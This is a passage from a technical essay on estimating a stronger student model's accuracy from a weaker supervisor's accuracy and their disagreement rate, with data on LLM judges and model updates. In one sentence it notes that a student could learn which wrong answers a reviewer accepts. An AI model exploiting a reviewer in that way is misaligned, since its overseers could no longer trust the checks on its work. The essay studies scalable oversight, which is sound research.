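If we know *u* and *v* separately, and not just overall accuracy, we can also check them against the share of people the reference flags. If both rates are 0.90, the reference must flag between 10% and 90% of any set of people. If it flags 5%, at least one of the assumed rates is wrong for those people.

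### Grouping by several weak labels

Maia Polo and colleagues extend the same idea to many imperfect labellers. Each combination of weak labels defines a group. For a spam filter, one group might be the comments that every rule marks as spam, and another might be the comments that only a keyword rule marks as spam.

A label model, which is a statistical model of how the weak labels relate to the truth, estimates the probability of each true label within a group. Developers can fit it without true labels if its assumptions hold. Suppose the label model estimates that 90% of the comments in one group are spam, and the classifier labels 85% of them as spam. The classifier's accuracy in that group is then between 0.75 and 0.95. The method adds up these limits over all groups.

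The label model thus plays the part of the known supervisor accuracy, and the intervals are only as good as its estimates. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the error in the bounds is at most proportional to the error in the label model. They also compare Snorkel, a common label model fitted without true labels, with an "oracle" version that estimates the same probabilities from true labels:

| Task | Label model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Actual accuracy |
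|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | Oracle | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| News topics (4 classes) | Snorkel | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Relations between words (9 classes) | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Relations between words (9 classes) | Snorkel | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The actual accuracies differ between versions because the label model also guides the classifier's training. All four intervals contain the actual accuracy, but they are wide. The oracle's interval for news topics is the widest, so better knowledge of the weak labels does not by itself produce a narrow interval. According to another theorem in the paper, the width shrinks to zero as the weak labels come closer to determining the true label.

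An experiment with YouTube comments illustrates this. The researchers asked Llama-2-13b-chat, a fairly small language model, whether each comment was spam, using three different prompts. The three sets of answers gave bounds too wide to be useful. Adding five good weak labels made the bounds much narrower and moved them up, while adding randomly generated labels had no such effect. (The researchers used true labels to pick the five good ones, which a developer without true labels could not do.)

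The bounds can also help a developer choose between classifiers. On two video tasks where the bounds were narrow, choosing the classifier with the best lower bound gave F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.96, compared with 0.71 and 0.91 when choosing with 100 labelled examples. On three text tasks, the two methods did about equally well.

### When the supervisor's accuracy is known only roughly

So far each accuracy has been an exact number. In practice a developer may know only that the supervisor is between 85% and 95% accurate. Each value in that range gives an interval for the student's accuracy, and the possible student accuracies are the union of these intervals. Obradović proves that the union is sharp if the individual intervals are.

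Take *d* = 0.10 on two-answer questions:

| Supervisor accuracy | Interval for student accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The union runs from 0.75 to 1.00. Its upper end comes from the middle of the range of supervisor accuracies, where the supervisor makes exactly as many errors as there are disagreements and the student could correct every error. A developer who tried only the two extreme accuracies would wrongly conclude that the student could be at most 95% accurate.

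The union bounds only the student's accuracy, so it can mislead when used to compare the student with the supervisor. A student accuracy of 0.75 and a supervisor accuracy of 0.95 each lie within their ranges, but they cannot occur together, because two labellers that disagree on 10% of questions can differ in accuracy by at most 10 points. Any comparison has to use the same value of *a* for both.

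### When it is not known at all

If nothing is known about *a*, the disagreement rate still limits which pairs of accuracies are possible. On two-answer questions the limits are

|*s* − *a*| ≤ *d* and *d* ≤ *a* + *s* ≤ 2 − *d*

These limits come from the triangle inequality and the extra constraint for two answers. With three or more answers, the limit *a* + *s* ≥ *d* again no longer applies. In Case A, the student's and supervisor's accuracies are within 10 percentage points of each other, and their average is between 0.05 and 0.95. In Case B, they are within 25 points, and the average is between 0.125 and 0.875. In both cases, the student's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1.

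Corrada-Emmanuel sets out to list every evaluation that the observed answers leave possible. For one labeller on a 10-question test with answers A and B, an evaluation consists of the number of questions whose true answer is A and the number of each type that the labeller gets right. There are 286 such evaluations before anyone sees the labeller's answers. If it answers A four times and B six times, only 35 remain, because anywhere from zero to four of its A answers and from zero to six of its B answers may be right. These 35 still include every total score from 0 to 10, so the answer counts alone don't limit the labeller's accuracy.

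His alarm for the two MT-Bench judges relies on similar counts. On 25 pairs of replies, the benchmark's researchers preferred the first reply 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. Suppose that, for each of the three verdicts, both judges were right on more than two-thirds of the pairs where that verdict is correct. GPT-4 chose the first reply only four times, so the first reply could be the correct choice for at most five pairs. The researchers chose the second reply 10 times, so it could be correct for at most 14. GPT-4 declared three ties, so at most four pairs could be true ties. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 pairs, so at least one judge must be no more than two-thirds accurate on at least one verdict.

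Corrada-Emmanuel puts the threshold at about 46% instead of two thirds, but his totals do not support the lower figure. If the correct verdicts were 6, 15 and 4, both judges could be at least two-thirds accurate on every verdict. This remains true given the pair-by-pair counts for the same judges in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), which show that they disagreed on nine of the 25 pairs. An alarm set at 50%, as in that paper, should not have gone off. GPT-4 did do badly on ties, recognising about 14% of those that human experts had declared, but nobody could have proved this from the judges' answers alone.

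In other cases, the pair-by-pair counts add information that the totals lack. The same paper gives an example in which two judges each prefer the first reply 10 times and declare 10 ties, but never agree on a pair. Their totals are identical, so an alarm that uses only totals does not go off. Yet *d* = 1, so the limits above give *a* + *s* ≤ 1, and the two judges cannot both be right more than half the time.

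### Where the figure for the supervisor comes from

These limits are too loose for most purposes, so someone has to measure *a* against a standard. That standard may have errors of its own, which someone would have to measure in turn. Obradović calls this a vicious cycle, and *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* describes it as an endless chain of validation. Pure counting avoids this problem because it requires no assumptions about any labeller, but as the 10-question test shows, it leaves most of what a developer wants to know undecided.

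The chain has to stop at an assumption that people find believable. For example, Obradović's figure of 90% for the laboratory COVID-19 test rests partly on a study that used three other laboratory tests to recheck negative samples from people who tested positive soon afterwards. If at least two of the three were positive, the researchers counted the original result as a missed infection. Their estimate was 90.3%, assuming that the combined retesting missed no infections. A sample with too little virus for any of the tests to detect would have made the estimate too high.

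Even if the supervisor's accuracy is measured well, it may be measured on the wrong questions. Questions whose answers have become known are often easier than the ones at issue, because someone was able to answer them. Obradović gives a medical example: a test's performance in patients with severe symptoms may not carry over to screening people who have none. In Case A, suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate on the questions used to measure it but only 70% accurate on the harder ones at issue. The student's accuracy then lies between 0.60 and 0.80, but the reported interval is 0.70 to 0.90. The upper half of that interval is impossible, and the mistake can't be detected from the two sets of answers.

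Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a model's reliability as a judge can vary. The judges had to mark other models' answers to benchmark questions as right or wrong. He scores a judge by the share of right answers it passes plus the share of wrong answers it fails, minus one, so that a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. Here are the scores of one judge, Mistral Large:

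| Subject | Marking Gemma 3 12B | Marking Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

So the judge's reliability depended on both the subject and whose answers it was marking. Both can affect the accuracy of any supervisor that checks a student's answers. If the supervisor answers the questions itself, its accuracy can still vary by subject, but it is the same whichever student we compare it with.

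The second kind matters because of a common shortcut. If we know how often a judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones, we can calculate the student's accuracy exactly from the share of answers the judge passes, using the same formula that gave the share of ill people. For example, if both rates are 0.90 and the judge passes 74% of answers, the student's accuracy is (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.80. We get a single value instead of an interval only because the two rates describe how the judge's errors line up with this particular student's, which *a* and *d* do not determine. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that the correction remains unbiased on new data under a "mild and realistic" assumption about the judge. As Fiedler states it, the assumption is that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right.

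His biology results show that correcting the verdicts can make the error worse when that assumption fails. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 13 points behind. When he applied one set of measured rates to both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Separate rates for each model gave an estimated difference near zero, with an interval more than 100 points wide.

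### Sampling error

The remaining doubt comes from estimating *a* and *d* on limited numbers of questions. Suppose that in Case A we estimate the supervisor's accuracy from 200 questions with known answers, of which it got 160 right, and the disagreement rate from 1,000 other questions. The estimated ends of the student's interval are still 0.70 and 0.90, but each now has a standard error of about 0.03.

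How far to widen the interval depends on whether it should contain the whole true interval or only the student's actual accuracy. At 95% confidence, it has to run from about 0.64 to 0.96 to contain the whole true interval. A range of 0.65 to 0.95 is enough to contain the student's accuracy, which cannot be near both ends at once, so the range can miss it at only one end. Obradović constructs regions of this narrower type, which cover each possible value with at least the stated probability. Maia Polo and colleagues instead give a separate confidence interval for each bound.

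Nearly all of the widening comes from measuring the supervisor on only 200 questions. Comparing the student and supervisor on 100,000 questions instead of 1,000 would leave the second interval at 0.65 to 0.95. Measuring the supervisor on 2,000 questions would narrow it to 0.68 to 0.92.

Chen and colleagues allow for the same problem in the toxicity data by replacing each model's measured rates with cautious lower limits, chosen so that all six hold at once with 95% confidence. This widens the range for the toxic share from 0.497–0.707 to 0.468–0.744. They call the increase modest, but add that a fully careful analysis would measure the rates on separate texts and also allow for sampling error in the models' verdicts.

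Having to estimate the supervisor's accuracy can weaken the conclusions much more when few labels are available. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, using a small set of human labels to measure a judge's accuracy and a large set of the judge's verdicts. One of their settings has a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. If those rates were known exactly, their formula would pass a model whose true failure rate was about 24%. If the rates were estimated from the 100 labels, the model's failure rate would have to be as low as about 19% for it to have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues call this difference in performance the "Oracle Gap", and every practical method they compared had one.

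They also compare their test with a simpler one that uses only the human labels. The judge helps only if it is accurate enough. Similarly, anyone who measures a supervisor's accuracy on 200 questions with known answers can give the student the same questions and measure its accuracy directly, without bounds. The intervals are useful when that direct measurement is unavailable, or when the supervisor's accuracy is more likely than the student's to carry over to the questions of interest.

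## The assumption that the student errs only where the supervisor errs

Every interval so far has allowed the student's mistakes to fall anywhere. A developer may believe that a more capable student gets right everything the supervisor gets right, and more besides. Error containment makes this belief precise by assuming that the student errs only where the supervisor errs, so there are no new errors and *n* = 0.

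Assuming that the student errs only where the supervisor errs (error containment) is stronger than assuming that the student is more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, including some the old version got right, so error containment does not hold. They call an update that meets the condition "globally compatible" and describe this as a nice ideal that is difficult to satisfy in practice.

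### From an interval to a single number

Without new errors, the student's accuracy is *s* = *a* + *c*. On two-answer questions every disagreement must then be a correction, so *c* = *d* and

*s* = *a* + *d*

In Case A this gives exactly 0.90. With three or more possible answers, a disagreement may also be two different errors. The corrections can then make up any part of the disagreements, from none to all, and the sharp interval is

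*a* ≤ *s* ≤ *a* + *d*

The mirror assumption is that the student never corrects the supervisor, so *c* = 0. It would suit a student that copies its supervisor imperfectly and adds slips of its own. On two-answer questions it gives *s* = *a* − *d*, which is 0.70 in Case A. Here is what each assumption implies for both cases:

| Assumption | Case A, two answers | Case A, three or more | Case B, two answers | Case B, three or more |
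|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Student at least as accurate (*s* ≥ *a*) | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Error containment (*n* = 0) | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.90 | impossible | impossible |
| No corrections (*c* = 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.75 |

In Case A with two answers, error containment and its mirror pick out opposite ends of the original interval.

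### Ruling it out without true labels

Under error containment, every disagreement falls on a question the supervisor gets wrong. There cannot be more disagreements than supervisor errors, so the assumption requires

*d* ≤ 1 − *a*

Case B fails this test because it has 250 disagreements and only 200 supervisor errors. The test is strictest for accurate supervisors. If the supervisor is 95% accurate, any disagreement rate above 5% rules out error containment.

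This result depends on the estimate of *a*, however. Case B would not refute the assumption if the supervisor were only 75% accurate. Suppose the estimate of 0.80 comes from 200 questions with known answers and the disagreement rate from 1,000 others. Even if the true disagreement rate equalled the supervisor's true error rate, sampling error would put the measured disagreement rate at least 5 points above the estimated error rate about 6% of the time. Case B would then narrowly fail to refute the assumption at the usual 5% level. With 2,000 known answers, the same figures would clearly refute it.

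A developer who knows the supervisor's accuracy on different groups of questions can apply the test to each group separately. The earlier variant of Case A passes overall but fails on its easy questions, where there were 60 disagreements and only 20 supervisor errors.

Passing the test does not confirm the assumption. Case A passes, yet all its disagreements may be new errors.

### Does it assume the conclusion?

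Under error containment, the student makes no new errors, so it is at least as accurate as the supervisor whatever the answers turn out to be. The assumption deserves suspicion when a developer uses it to show that the student is no worse, because it guarantees that result before the developer collects any data.

On two-answer questions, the assumption does add something, because it fixes the size of the gain. In Case A, assuming only that the student is at least as accurate as the supervisor (*s* ≥ *a*) implies a gain between 0 and 10 points, while error containment implies a gain of exactly 10. With three or more possible answers, error containment gives the same interval as *s* ≥ *a* as long as the disagreements do not outnumber the supervisor's errors, so it adds nothing beyond the conclusion itself.

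Even with two possible answers, the exact figure that follows from error containment is the highest accuracy that *a* and *d* allow, and it rises with every disagreement, whether the student corrects an error or makes a new one. If a student copied an 80% accurate supervisor but reversed its answer on 100 of 1,000 questions picked at random, about 80 of the reversals would be new errors and 20 would be corrections. The student would be about 74% accurate, but the figure under error containment would be 90%. With 200 random reversals, the student's accuracy would fall to about 68%, while the figure under error containment would rise to 100%.

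### Allowing a few new errors

A more cautious developer might assume only that new errors are rare, making up at most a share ε of all questions. On two-answer questions each new error takes the place of a correction, so it costs the student two right answers relative to the best case, and *s* = *a* + *d* − 2*n*. The student's accuracy is therefore at least

*a* + *d* − 2ε

This exceeds *a* only when ε is below *d*/2. In Case A the limit is 0.05, or 50 of the supervisor's 800 right answers. The student is therefore certain to be more accurate than the supervisor if it loses at most 6% of those 800 answers, but not if it might lose 7%.

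With three or more possible answers, every disagreement that is not a new error may be a differing error, which does not raise the student's accuracy, so the only guarantee is *s* ≥ *a* − ε. This shows that the student is not much worse than the supervisor when ε is small, but even ε = 0 does not show that it is better.

| Largest share of new errors (ε) | Case A, two answers | Case A, three or more | Case B, two answers | Case B, three or more |
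|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.90 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.02 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.90 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.05 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.95 |

A limit of 0.10 on new errors is useless in Case A, where the disagreement rate is itself only 0.10. In Case B, with two answers, the same limit proves that the student is at least 5 points more accurate than its supervisor, because if at most 100 of the 250 disagreements are new errors, at least 150 must be corrections. So an observer who has good reason to trust such a limit learns more from a student that disagrees often. That reason has to come from evidence beyond the two sets of answers, such as true labels for a sample of the questions.

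### Newer models that fail questions their predecessors got right

New errors matter to software developers because users notice when an update breaks something that used to work. Researchers who study model updates call such an error a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures negative flips as a share of all test items, which equals *n* when the old model is the supervisor and the new one is the student. Other studies measure them as a share of the old model's right answers, which gives a larger number.

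Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six benchmarks. The newer model was more accurate in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in all 30 it got some questions wrong that the older model had answered correctly. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older Qwen model chose the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

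| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Share of the old model's right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, graduate-level science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
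| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

On MMLU-Pro, the losses are between 7% and 12% of all questions. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, it got 365 of 3,000 questions (12%) wrong that Qwen2.5 had got right. It was still 2 points more accurate, so it must have corrected Qwen2.5's errors on about 14% of all questions.

Some of these losses are less serious than they look. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and on GPQA they did little better than chance, so some of the right answers that the new model lost may have been lucky guesses by the old one. All the models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and date from 2023 to 2025. The lowest rate comes from a pair that had nearly mastered GSM8K. Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 solved. The rate is low partly because a very accurate model makes few errors, and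 so few new ones. Error containment is therefore nearly true of any nearly perfect student, but a developer without true labels doesn't know whether the student is nearly perfect.

Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that could reveal negative flips, and one of their results shows why true labels matter. On MMLU-Pro, they measured how far the two models' probabilities for the possible answers differed. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, this measure ranked a negative flip above a question without one at least 94% of the time. This is expected, because any change from a correct answer is a new error. When they included the questions the old model had got wrong, the figure fell to between 67% and 77% (guessing would give 50%), because a large difference could then also mean that the new model had corrected the old model's error or made a different one.

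The pattern is older than language models. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. For each task, the second classifier performed better overall, but it was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the first had got right.

Current models from different companies also differ widely in which questions they get right. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, missing 29 questions. But 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and all 15 missed the other five. Gemini therefore missed 24 questions, about 8% of the total, that at least one other model answered correctly.

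These models are not supervisor and student pairs, and the 8% compares one model with 14 others together. If any one of the 14 were the supervisor, the best model's new errors would be at most 8% and probably fewer. Some of the 24 may be lucky guesses, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Still, because the 24 questions are spread over 14 models, at least one weaker model must have been right on two or more questions that the best model missed. Manrique and colleagues found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If supervisors and students behave similarly, it is fairly rare for them to give different wrong answers to the same question, so the lower end of the interval for three or more answers is pessimistic.

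### Students trained by a weaker supervisor

A student that learns from its supervisor's labels might keep more of the supervisor's right answers than an independently trained model would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports data on 12 supervisor-student pairs, averaged over 15 two-answer language tasks. The supervisors, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, learned from true labels, and the students, with 7 to 9 billion, learned from the supervisors' answers. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, and the students averaged 82.5% after training.

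The researchers also trained the larger models on true labels for comparison. On questions that both the supervisor and this comparison model got right, the student was wrong about 3% of the time. On questions that the supervisor got right and the comparison model got wrong, the student was wrong about 58% of the time. Together with the average accuracies, these figures imply that the student made new errors on roughly 4% of all questions and disagreed with the supervisor on 11% or 12%, which is close to Case A.

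Assuming error containment would have led to an estimate of about 91% for the students' accuracy, some 8 points too high. The test would not have exposed the mistake, because the disagreement rate is well below the supervisors' error rate of 20.8%. The relaxed version works better, since with this much disagreement, a 5% limit on new errors would have been enough to show that the students were more accurate than their supervisors. But the averages probably overstate how well the students do, because the researchers dropped three weaker supervisors after finding that training on their labels made the student less accurate on some tasks.

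Some new errors come from chance in training. Retraining models on a different random half of the true labels changed about 10% of their predictions. If two equally accurate versions of a model disagree on 10% of two-answer questions, each must be right on half of those, so each gets 5% of all questions wrong that the other gets right. For error containment to hold, a student would have to avoid even these chance errors wherever its supervisor is right.

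The film-review experiment by Lang and colleagues shows how poor a guide the test can be. Among negative reviews, the disagreement rate (12%) was just above the supervisor's error rate (11%), which rules out error containment, yet new errors come to only about 2.5% of reviews. Among positive reviews, the disagreement rate (29%) was below the supervisor's error rate (33%), so error containment passes the test, yet new errors come to about 15.5% and outnumber the corrections. (These shares of new errors are approximate, because the published rates are the worst of five training runs.)

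### Securing it by construction

If error containment seldom arises by itself, developers can try to build it in. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) studies how to update stored predictions for a large set of unlabelled items when a presumably better model becomes available. Its method estimates probabilities to decide whether to replace a stored prediction when the new model disagrees with it. The aim is to avoid overwriting correct predictions, but the method can only limit new errors, not exclude them.

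Training methods have the same limitation. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that explicitly constrains ε, requiring negative flips to be zero or below a set constant, and then relaxes the constraint so that a model can be trained on it. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that training for compatibility cut negative flips by 40% when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, but by only 1% to 5% for updates with a large performance gap. This is discouraging for the use of such training on a student far more capable than its supervisor.

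Another approach is to fall back on the old model when the new one seems likely to be wrong. In three of their comparisons, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Even the better warning signal in each comparison flagged only 29% to 40% of the negative flips, and sending a question back discards the new model's answer even when that answer is right.

A certificate, meaning a proof that a computer can check, is more reliable. Suppose a combined system gives the supervisor's answer unless the student supplies a certificate for its own. If the checker is sound, every override is correct. If we treat the combined system as the student, *d* is the share of questions on which it overrides the supervisor. The system makes no new errors and no differing errors, so *s* = *a* + *d* holds for any number of possible answers. In Case A its accuracy would be 0.90. This figure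 doesn't cover the student's unproven answers, which may be much less accurate.

Certificates also reverse the conclusion we draw from a failed test. If the student proved its answer on all 250 disagreements in Case B, the supervisor would have to be wrong on at least 250 questions. Its accuracy would then be at most 0.75, so the assumed 0.80 would be wrong. We could not detect this error from the disagreement rate alone.

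A certificate such as a counterexample may show that the supervisor's answer is wrong without showing that the student's answer is right. The student still errs only where the supervisor errs, but with three or more possible answers some overrides may replace one error with another, so the student's accuracy can again be anywhere from *a* to *a* + *d*. A computer can also confirm a proof of the wrong statement, so someone has to check that the formal version of a question matches the original.

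Most questions cannot be settled by this kind of proof. No program can prove which of two chat replies is better, or how a Colombian court should rule. Developers can use expert review or software tests instead, but these sometimes accept wrong answers. Even a low acceptance rate for wrong answers can let in many new errors if the student proposes many wrong overrides. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct override and 10% of incorrect ones. On 1,000 two-answer questions, the student proposes 220 overrides, of which 20 are correct and 200 are incorrect. The reviewer accepts the 20 correct overrides and about 20 incorrect ones, so the combined system is about as accurate as the supervisor alone.

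A developer can detect this danger without true labels by counting the proposals. With 220 proposals and a 10% acceptance rate for incorrect ones, up to about 22 of the 40 accepted overrides could be new errors, which is more than half. If the reviewer accepted only 1% of incorrect proposals, the expected number of new errors would be at most about 2 in 22 overrides, and the system would be at least 1.7 points more accurate than the supervisor. This reasoning holds only if the reviewer is as reliable on this student's proposals as on the ones used to measure its acceptance rate, which would not be the case if the student had learned which wrong answers the reviewer accepts.

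## Assumptions about how often the two are wrong together

Error containment fails if the student gets even one question wrong that the supervisor gets right. A developer can make a weaker assumption about how often the two are wrong on the same questions. Their errors might be unrelated, or they might overlap more than chance would produce, because the two models learned from similar text or because one learned from the other. If the errors are unrelated, *a* and *d* can be enough to prove that the student is more accurate than its supervisor, but most measurements contradict this assumption. Overlapping errors fit the measurements better, but assuming them can only lower the upper bound on the student's accuracy.

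### Unrelated errors

Error independence is the assumption that whether the student is right does not depend on whether the supervisor is right. The student's accuracy is then *s* on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, and also *s* on the questions it gets right. Corrections make up a share (1 − *a*)*s* of all questions, and new errors a share *a*(1 − *s*). On two-answer questions there are no other disagreements, so

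*d* = (1 − *a*)*s* + *a*(1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*a* − *d*) / (2*a* − 1)

(There is no solution at *a* = 0.5 because a supervisor that is right half the time would disagree with every such student on half the questions.)

In Case B this is 0.55 / 0.60, or about 0.917. The student corrects about 183 of the supervisor's 200 errors and makes about 67 new ones. The assumption reduces a 40-point interval to a single number well above the supervisor's 0.80. Medical researchers have long made the same assumption. Obradović cites work from as early as 1966 showing that a new test's performance can be calculated exactly if its errors are unrelated to the reference test's among ill people and, separately, among healthy people.

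In Case A the formula gives a student accuracy of 1.167, which is impossible. Under independence, the disagreement rate is a weighted average of 1 − *a*, the rate for a perfect student, and *a*, the rate for a student that is always wrong. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the rate must lie between 0.20 and 0.80. A student that disagrees on only 100 questions must repeat at least 100 of the supervisor's 200 errors. If its errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, it would also be wrong on at least half of the other 800 questions, and the two would disagree on at least 400.

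Under independence, a student is more accurate than a supervisor with *a* above 0.5 exactly when

*d* < 2*a*(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the disagreement rate of two labellers who both have accuracy *a* and whose errors are unrelated. For *a* = 0.80 it is 0.32. Under this assumption, less disagreement indicates a more accurate student, because a student with unrelated errors can agree often with a good supervisor only by being right often. Under error containment, the reverse is true. A developer therefore has to decide which assumption to make before interpreting the disagreement rate.

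The estimate also depends heavily on the supervisor's accuracy. In Case B, the formula would give a student accuracy of 100% if the supervisor were 75% accurate, but only 85.7%, barely better than the supervisor, if the supervisor were 85% accurate.

Independence can fail even when the models have nothing in common except the questions. Suppose half the questions are easy for both models, half are harder for both, and the errors are unrelated within each half:

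| | 500 easy questions | 500 hard questions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Student accuracy | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.039 | 0.423 | 0.231 |
| Student accuracy from the formula | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The formula is correct within each half of the questions but 5 points too high for the full set. Both models are wrong on about 34 questions, compared with 20 if their errors were independent at their overall accuracies. A developer who can't sort the questions by difficulty would not notice the mistake.

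### Errors that overlap at least as much as chance

Positive error dependence is the assumption that the two are wrong together at least as often as independence would imply. They are both wrong on a share 1 − *a* − *c* of the questions, so the assumption requires

1 − *a* − *c* ≥ (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

This simplifies to *c* ≤ (1 − *a*)*s*, meaning that the student corrects no more errors than an unrelated student of the same accuracy would. On two-answer questions *c* = (*s* − *a* + *d*)/2, and substituting this gives, for any supervisor that is right more than half the time,

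*s* ≤ (*a* − *d*) / (2*a* − 1)

The exact value under independence is now an upper limit on student accuracy. In Case B the interval shrinks from 0.55–0.95 to 0.55–0.917. The lower end stays at 0.55 because a student that makes no corrections easily satisfies the assumption.

Assuming that the two models' errors overlap more than chance does not narrow the interval in Case A, which stays at 0.70 to 0.90. With 100 disagreements and 200 supervisor errors, the student repeats at least half of the errors under every possible answer key, which is more than chance would produce. In general, the assumption adds nothing when there are two possible answers, the supervisor is right more than half the time, and *d* is below 1 − *a*, because *a* and *d* then already imply it.

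The assumption makes it easier to prove that a student is less accurate than its supervisor. For a supervisor with 80% accuracy, it lowers the disagreement rate above which this is certain from 0.40 to 0.32.

With three or more possible answers, the upper limit on *s* is slightly looser. If the two are wrong together at least as often as chance predicts, they are also right together at least as often as chance predicts, which means on at least a share *a* × *s* of the questions. They agree on all of those questions, so 1 − *d* ≥ *a* × *s*, and *s* is at most (1 − *d*)/*a*. In Case B this limit is about 0.94.

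### A student that repeats more errors than it corrects

A stronger assumption, called the tendency to wrongly agree, is that when the supervisor errs, the student is at least as likely to repeat the error as to correct it. Obradović formalized it for medical tests, where researchers had discussed it loosely as "highly correlated" errors. In his version, the assumption can be made for ill people, healthy people or both.

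The assumption can be believable, as in his main example. A laboratory COVID-19 test almost always detects any virus in the sample, so when it misses an infection, the swab probably picked up no virus. A rapid test on a second swab from the same spot will probably miss the infection too. Two tuberculosis skin tests may similarly share errors because both measure the same immune reaction.

To find the limit on accuracy, compare it with the rate of agreement. The two labellers agree where both are right and where the student repeats an error. The student is right where both are right and where it makes a correction. If repeated errors are at least as common as corrections, the student's accuracy can't exceed the rate of agreement, 1 − *d*. Combined with the limit from the number of disagreements, this gives

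*s* ≤ min(*a* + *d*, 1 − *d*)

for any number of possible answers. With two answers, the same limit follows from *c* ≤ (1 − *a*)/2, because the student can correct at most half of the supervisor's errors. The score that a developer gets by treating the supervisor's answers as the truth, which is normally unreliable in both directions, therefore becomes an upper limit.

In Case B the student can correct at most 100 of the supervisor's 200 errors, so at least 150 of the 250 disagreements are new errors. The interval becomes 0.55 to 0.75, and the student is certainly less accurate than its supervisor. The interval in Case A is again unchanged, because even if all 100 disagreements are corrections, the student still repeats the other 100 errors.

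| Assumption (two answers) | Case A | Case B | With *a* = 0.80, student certainly worse if *d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Error independence | impossible | 0.917 | 0.32 |
| Positive error dependence | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.917 | 0.32 |
| Tendency to wrongly agree | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.20 |

In Obradović's earlier example, the reference test's accuracy is 0.90, and the new test's could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00. If the new test tends to wrongly agree with the reference only for ill people, the upper bound falls to 0.95. If it does so for healthy people too, the upper bound falls to 0.90, so the new test can't be more accurate than the reference.

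The assumption also limits how accurate the student can be, even before its answers are compared with the supervisor's. A student that repeats at least half of the supervisor's errors must make at least half as many errors as the supervisor. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the student can be at most 90% accurate. A developer who expects more than that can't also assume a tendency to wrongly agree.

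### Why overlap cannot certify a student

Suppose the student in Case B repeats all 200 of the supervisor's errors and adds 250 of its own. Its accuracy is 0.55, the lowest value that *a* and *d* allow, and it shares as many errors with the supervisor as possible. Assuming that the two share at least some minimum number of errors therefore cannot rule out this student or raise the lower end of the interval. It can only lower the upper end, by ruling out students that correct many of the supervisor's errors and so share few of them.

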